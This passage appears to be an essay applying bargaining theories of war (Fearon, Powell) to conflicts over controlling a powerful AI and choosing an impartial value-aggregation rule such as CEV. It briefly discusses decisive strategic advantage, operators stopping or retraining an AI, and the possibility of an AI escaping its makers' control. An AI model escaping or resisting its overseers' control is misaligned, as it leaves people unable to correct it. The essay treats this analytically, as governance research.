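| A compromise that both peoples like | 60 | 60 | Nobody |

The South would rather fight than accept a rule that gives it nothing, but it won't fight a rule that gives it 60. If that 60 comes out of a fixed total of 100, though, the North gets only 40 and has a reason to fight. An impartial rule doesn't depend on who would win a war. That is part of what makes it fair, but it also means a small, well-armed people may prefer a war to a fair count. This problem doesn't arise in the last row because the two peoples want partly different things, so a compromise can be worth more than half the prize to each.

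A larger prize makes an acceptable split harder to find. When control is worth 100, both sides prefer peace if the South gets between 10 and 50. If control is worth 1,000 and each side still loses 20 by fighting, whoever wins, the South must get between 280 and 320 for both to prefer peace. The range is still 40 wide, but that is now 4 percent of the prize instead of 40 percent.

Overconfidence can then easily prevent a deal. If the prize is 100, no split can satisfy both sides once each overestimates its chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points, but if the prize is 1,000, the threshold is only 2 points. People would probably fight harder for a larger prize, though, and the extra destruction would give them more reason to settle.

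### Promises the losers can't trust

Suppose the North is about to launch an AI and promises to give the South 40 afterwards. The South can expect only 10 from fighting now. But once the AI is running, the South's chance of winning a war falls from 30 percent to zero, so the North can safely break its promise. The South therefore has to compare the 10 it expects from fighting now with whatever the North chooses to give it later.

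Fearon calls this a commitment problem. It can cause a war even if both sides want to avoid one and understand each other perfectly. In his account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept when its rival is stronger, even if it never expects the rival to attack.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power explain several kinds of war, including wars to stop a rival from growing stronger and wars over land that would strengthen its owner. The launch of a very powerful AI could shift power more in a day than an arms race does in decades.

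Powell also argues that people who fight over something indivisible have a commitment problem. Suppose nobody can divide the city, so the two peoples agree to a lottery that gives the South a 30 percent chance of winning it. Before the draw, the lottery is worth 30 to the South and 70 to the North, which is better for both than fighting. After the draw, the loser has nothing and might as well fight. According to Fearon, Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war, but they had many more contracts to share in future, whereas the two peoples would hold their lottery only once.

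Either side might also gain by striking first, for instance by seizing the computers. In Fearon's model, no peaceful split can last if the advantage of attacking first is worth more than both sides' combined costs of fighting. If the prize is worth 100 and each side's costs are 20, attacking first would have to raise a side's chance of winning by more than 40 percentage points over waiting to be attacked. If the prize is worth 1,000, the threshold is 4 points. Fearon doubts that this alone causes many wars. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly that attacking first gave an advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then.

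A commitment problem goes away if someone can enforce the agreement, and a powerful AI might be able to. If both peoples could check before launch that the AI would give the South its 40 no matter what the North ordered later, the South would no longer have to trust the North. This seems to be the best reason to think a fair rule could prevent a fight over the AI.

The guarantee has to last, yet Yudkowsky wanted to let a strong enough majority rewrite CEV completely. That protects humanity from the programmers' mistakes but makes the guarantee less valuable to any group that a majority might turn against.

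The North could instead share the source of its new power by letting the South run half the computers. Fearon mentions a precedent in European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, and sometimes did. But the South would need its half before the launch.

### What an impartial rule leaves open

Suppose both peoples agree that the AI should treat everyone's values impartially. They could still disagree about how to do this.

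| Decision | What Northerners might propose | What Southerners might propose |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to count | Everyone whose family comes from the city | Everyone who lives there now |
| On what date | Before the latest Southern settlers arrived | Today |
| What weights to use | Half for each people | The same for each person |
| What scale to use | How much people would sacrifice | The same range for everyone |
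| How far to extrapolate | Only far enough to correct factual errors | Until people have grown up further together |
| Who runs the machine | The engineers who built it | A joint team with Southern inspectors |

Either side can defend all its proposals without naming itself. Earlier examples showed how much weights and scales can matter, and the other choices can also change who wins.

Deciding how far to extrapolate people's values is difficult even for those who aren't trying to make their own side win. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine how Americans in 1800 would react to the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. Letting people veto whatever shocks them now may prevent moral progress, but without a veto, a Northerner has to accept that her descendants' extrapolated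 wishes might abandon everything she wants to protect. A group with a majority today has reason to ask for a short extrapolation, while one that expects to win converts will want a longer one.

Control of the AI matters even if everyone accepts the rule, because its operators might be able to stop it, alter its data or read its forecasts before anyone else. The location of its computers matters too. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon explains that the Finns refused largely because they didn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more, and the refusal led to war. Southerners could have the same worry about letting the North house the AI's computers.

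Rules based on headcounts also reward people for changing the population before the count. Suppose there are 501,000 Northerners and 499,000 Southerners, and the larger group will get the city. The South could gain a majority by bringing in 2,001 settlers, driving out 2,001 Northerners or converting 1,001 of them. Adding up utilities can reward the same conduct, because a small change in numbers can flip the result when the groups are nearly equal. Sharing power in proportion to population prevents that sudden flip, but it rewards a group for every extra supporter, however large the group already is.

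If the AI's makers announced that they would count everyone's values in ten years, both peoples might spend the decade encouraging births, moving settlers and taking over schools. Hibbard's design stops an AI from increasing its score by creating people who are easy to please, but it can't stop people from raising more supporters before the AI exists.

The makers could count people as of a past date, so that new settlers wouldn't count. To remove the reward for killing or expelling people after that date, the AI would have to keep counting them, perhaps by using records of what they wanted. But a past date would still reward whoever drove people out before it. Giving each of two peoples half the weight would remove the reward for outnumbering the other, but it would reward a people for registering as several groups. Extrapolating people's values might leave intact a loyalty that parents sincerely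 taught their children.

### Would abundance, fear or ignorance keep the peace?

If AI makes everyone enormously rich, a larger share may not be worth a fight. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argued that new technology could make nearly everyone much better off, so cooperating would be safer. A later article with the same title uses logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same amount.

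We can use its assumptions to work out when taking more than an equal share is worth the risk. Suppose each of the two peoples starts with half of all resources. In the table, gains are natural logarithms, and a people that tries to take 90 percent and fails keeps its half.

| Total resources afterwards | Gain from an equal share | Gain from taking 90 percent | Chance of success that justifies trying |
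|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0.59 | Any |
| 1.5 times as much | 0.41 | 0.99 | More than 41% |
| 1,000 times as much | 6.91 | 7.50 | More than 92% |

Taking 90 percent adds 0.59 to the gain from an equal share, whatever the total is, because 90 percent is 1.8 times 50 percent. But with a thousandfold increase, a people that tries for the extra 0.59 and fails loses a certain gain of 6.91. The article puts more emphasis on psychology. According to a footnote, someone with $100,000 a year would probably be more eager to double that than to double a windfall of $100 million, although a logarithm gives both doublings the same value. Even without this psychology, sharing makes sense if a fight puts the windfall at risk.

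The argument is much weaker for things that growth can't multiply. Suppose a Northerner also assigns 20 to governing the city alone and nothing to sharing it. An equal share of everything is still worth 6.91 to her, but a successful grab is now worth 27.5, so a chance of just over 25 percent justifies trying. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges that competition for status limits the argument and that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". It also claims that states can defend themselves securely against much richer rivals, which would give the South less reason to fear the North's growth, but it leaves the argument for that claim to other work.

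Fear of a shared disaster might also prevent a fight. *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody can yet give a superintelligence particular goals, so the first to build one would not control it. Leaders who see it as a prize might join a race that kills everyone. The supplement therefore advises them to agree to halt development before they discuss whose values a safe superintelligence should have.

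Suppose a fight over control carries a 20 percent chance that the winner will hurriedly launch an AI that kills everyone, an outcome the South values at −100. Fighting is then worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 20 = −16 to the South, so it would rather get nothing than fight. Fear of this outcome can therefore prevent conflict, but it also lets the North offer the South a much worse deal. The danger deters the South only if the South believes in it, and the deterrent weakens if engineers learn to control an AI's goals. The same advance would make a rule like CEV usable and control of the AI worth winning.

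The supplement suggests extrapolating the values of all living humans if people ever have to choose whose values to use. It calls this the obvious default for people who disagree, without claiming that it is ideal. This is sensible because once one group excludes its enemies, every other group will want to do the same. But the default only settles whose values count, so most of the other disputes remain open.

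Not knowing the outcome can also help prevent a fight. Suppose two equally strong peoples, the North and the South, each think an impartial rule is equally likely to favour either side, so each values it at 50. Fighting is worth 30 to each, so both accept the rule. If they then learn that the rule will give everything to the North, the South will prefer to fight.

Powell describes a similar case from the 1930s. Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions. As it became more certain about his aims, it became less willing to satisfy them. An AI that could work out what everyone would want after long reflection could probably also tell people who was going to win, which might end the ignorance that made the rule acceptable. But secrecy doesn't always help, because if each side hides its strength, both may expect to win the fight, and then no peaceful split will satisfy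 them.

### When other people's values look worthless

In the examples so far, a people gets nothing if its rival controls the AI. Most people would probably rate their rival's future higher than that. Suppose the South values a future controlled by the North at v. If it fights, it has a 30 percent chance of getting 100 and a 70 percent chance of getting v, and it pays 20 either way. So it fights if:

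30 + 0.7v − 20 > v

This is true only when v is less than about 33. If Southerners think the North's future would be at least a third as good as their own, they have no reason to fight, even if the rule gives the North complete control.

A common argument about AI could make people expect much less from their rivals. According to this argument, a powerful AI with slightly wrong values would produce an almost worthless future. For example, if it valued happiness but left out people's dislike of boredom, it might repeat one perfect experience forever. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't apply to other people. Some of his friends think that repeating perfect experiences forever would be fine. If they still thought so after reflection, then by the same standard they couldn't be trusted with the future either.

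People's moral views may agree about everyday cases but diverge once someone has the power to take them to extremes. For example, classical utilitarians want to relieve pain, and so do negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might eliminate all life to prevent suffering. Someone who takes this argument far enough will trust only her own values, and will even worry that reading a book might change them.

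Carlsmith doesn't hold this view and says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He expects a great many people, given such power, would create a future much better than one full of paperclips. But whether people's values would converge on reflection is an empirical question, and he thinks optimists haven't shown that they would. A Southerner persuaded that small differences in values ruin everything, and that Northerners won't come to agree with her, will put v close to zero. Warnings meant to make people careful with AI could therefore make them more willing to fight each other.

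In his next essay, Carlsmith discusses how people with different values already live together. He imagines a kind, law-abiding sect whose members buy paperclips and stack them in their gardens. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but by ordinary liberal standards it's none of their business. Fearing that people will kill or rob you is different from fearing that they will fill the future with things you consider pointless. If Southerners were confident that a Northern AI would never harm them or take their property, they might value the North's future at well over 33, even if they cared little for the rest of that future.

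This seems a more realistic way to prevent a war than getting everyone to agree about what is good. But Carlsmith acknowledges that it is often hard to say what belongs to whom, and the two peoples disagree about that. The South would also need some assurance that the North would keep respecting its property after the launch, so the commitment problem remains.

### Rivals who might share the same values

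Countries could fight over AI even if they wanted the same things from it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for superintelligence. It estimates that the only country to build a superintelligence would be more than 50 percent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning no other country could restrain it. Its earlier treaties would then do little to constrain it, so a rival might have a self-interested reason to attack before the superintelligence was ready. The essay attributes essentially the same argument to *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

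Secrecy would make this worse. Satellites can show how large a rival's data centres are but not what software they run, so each country could misjudge how close the other was. The 50 percent figure is one writer's judgement. The case for attacking would be weaker if the figure were lower or if a slower launch gave rivals time to catch up.

This conflict can arise even if the two countries have the same values. Both might want peace, health and prosperity for everyone, yet fear being at the other's mercy. According to the essay, if the leading country could guarantee to share the benefits, its rival would much prefer this to risking a nuclear war. An impartial rule might help such countries, but only if they could trust each other not to change it.

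Some historical evidence suggests that changes in power can matter more than the rivals' values. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war rather than a war of conquest. In 1914, for example, German leaders feared that Russia was becoming too strong. Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk war but probably wasn't enough to cause it.

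A dispute over AI may be about values, power or safety. Suppose everyone could verify that an AI would serve all people impartially, and that nobody could ever change this. A country that only feared domination would no longer object. One that wanted its own religion to prevail would still object, because its dispute is about values. So would a country that expected the AI to escape control, whatever values its makers intended it to have. An aggregation rule can help settle disputes about values, but disputes about power call for enforceable promises, and disputes about safety call for evidence that the AI is safe.

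These motives are hard to tell apart. A government that wants to overtake its rival can say that the rival's AI is unsafe, and may believe it. Firms can have the same mixture of motives. Two firms in one country can normally rely on its courts to enforce an agreement, so their commitment problem is less severe than the one between states. But the courts can't enforce an agreement if one firm, or a small group inside it, secretly controls an AI more powerful than the government.

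*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests using better lie detectors to check whether leaders intend to keep their treaties. These would help when a leader is bluffing, but even a sincere leader may change her mind or lose office once her country is strong enough to ignore the treaty. The paper also suggests an AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. This looks more promising, because Northerners and Southerners could both want such a rule without agreeing about the city. But the North can remove the refusal if it can retrain the AI after launch, so the South would have to care at least as much about who can retrain the AI as about how the AI combines people's values.
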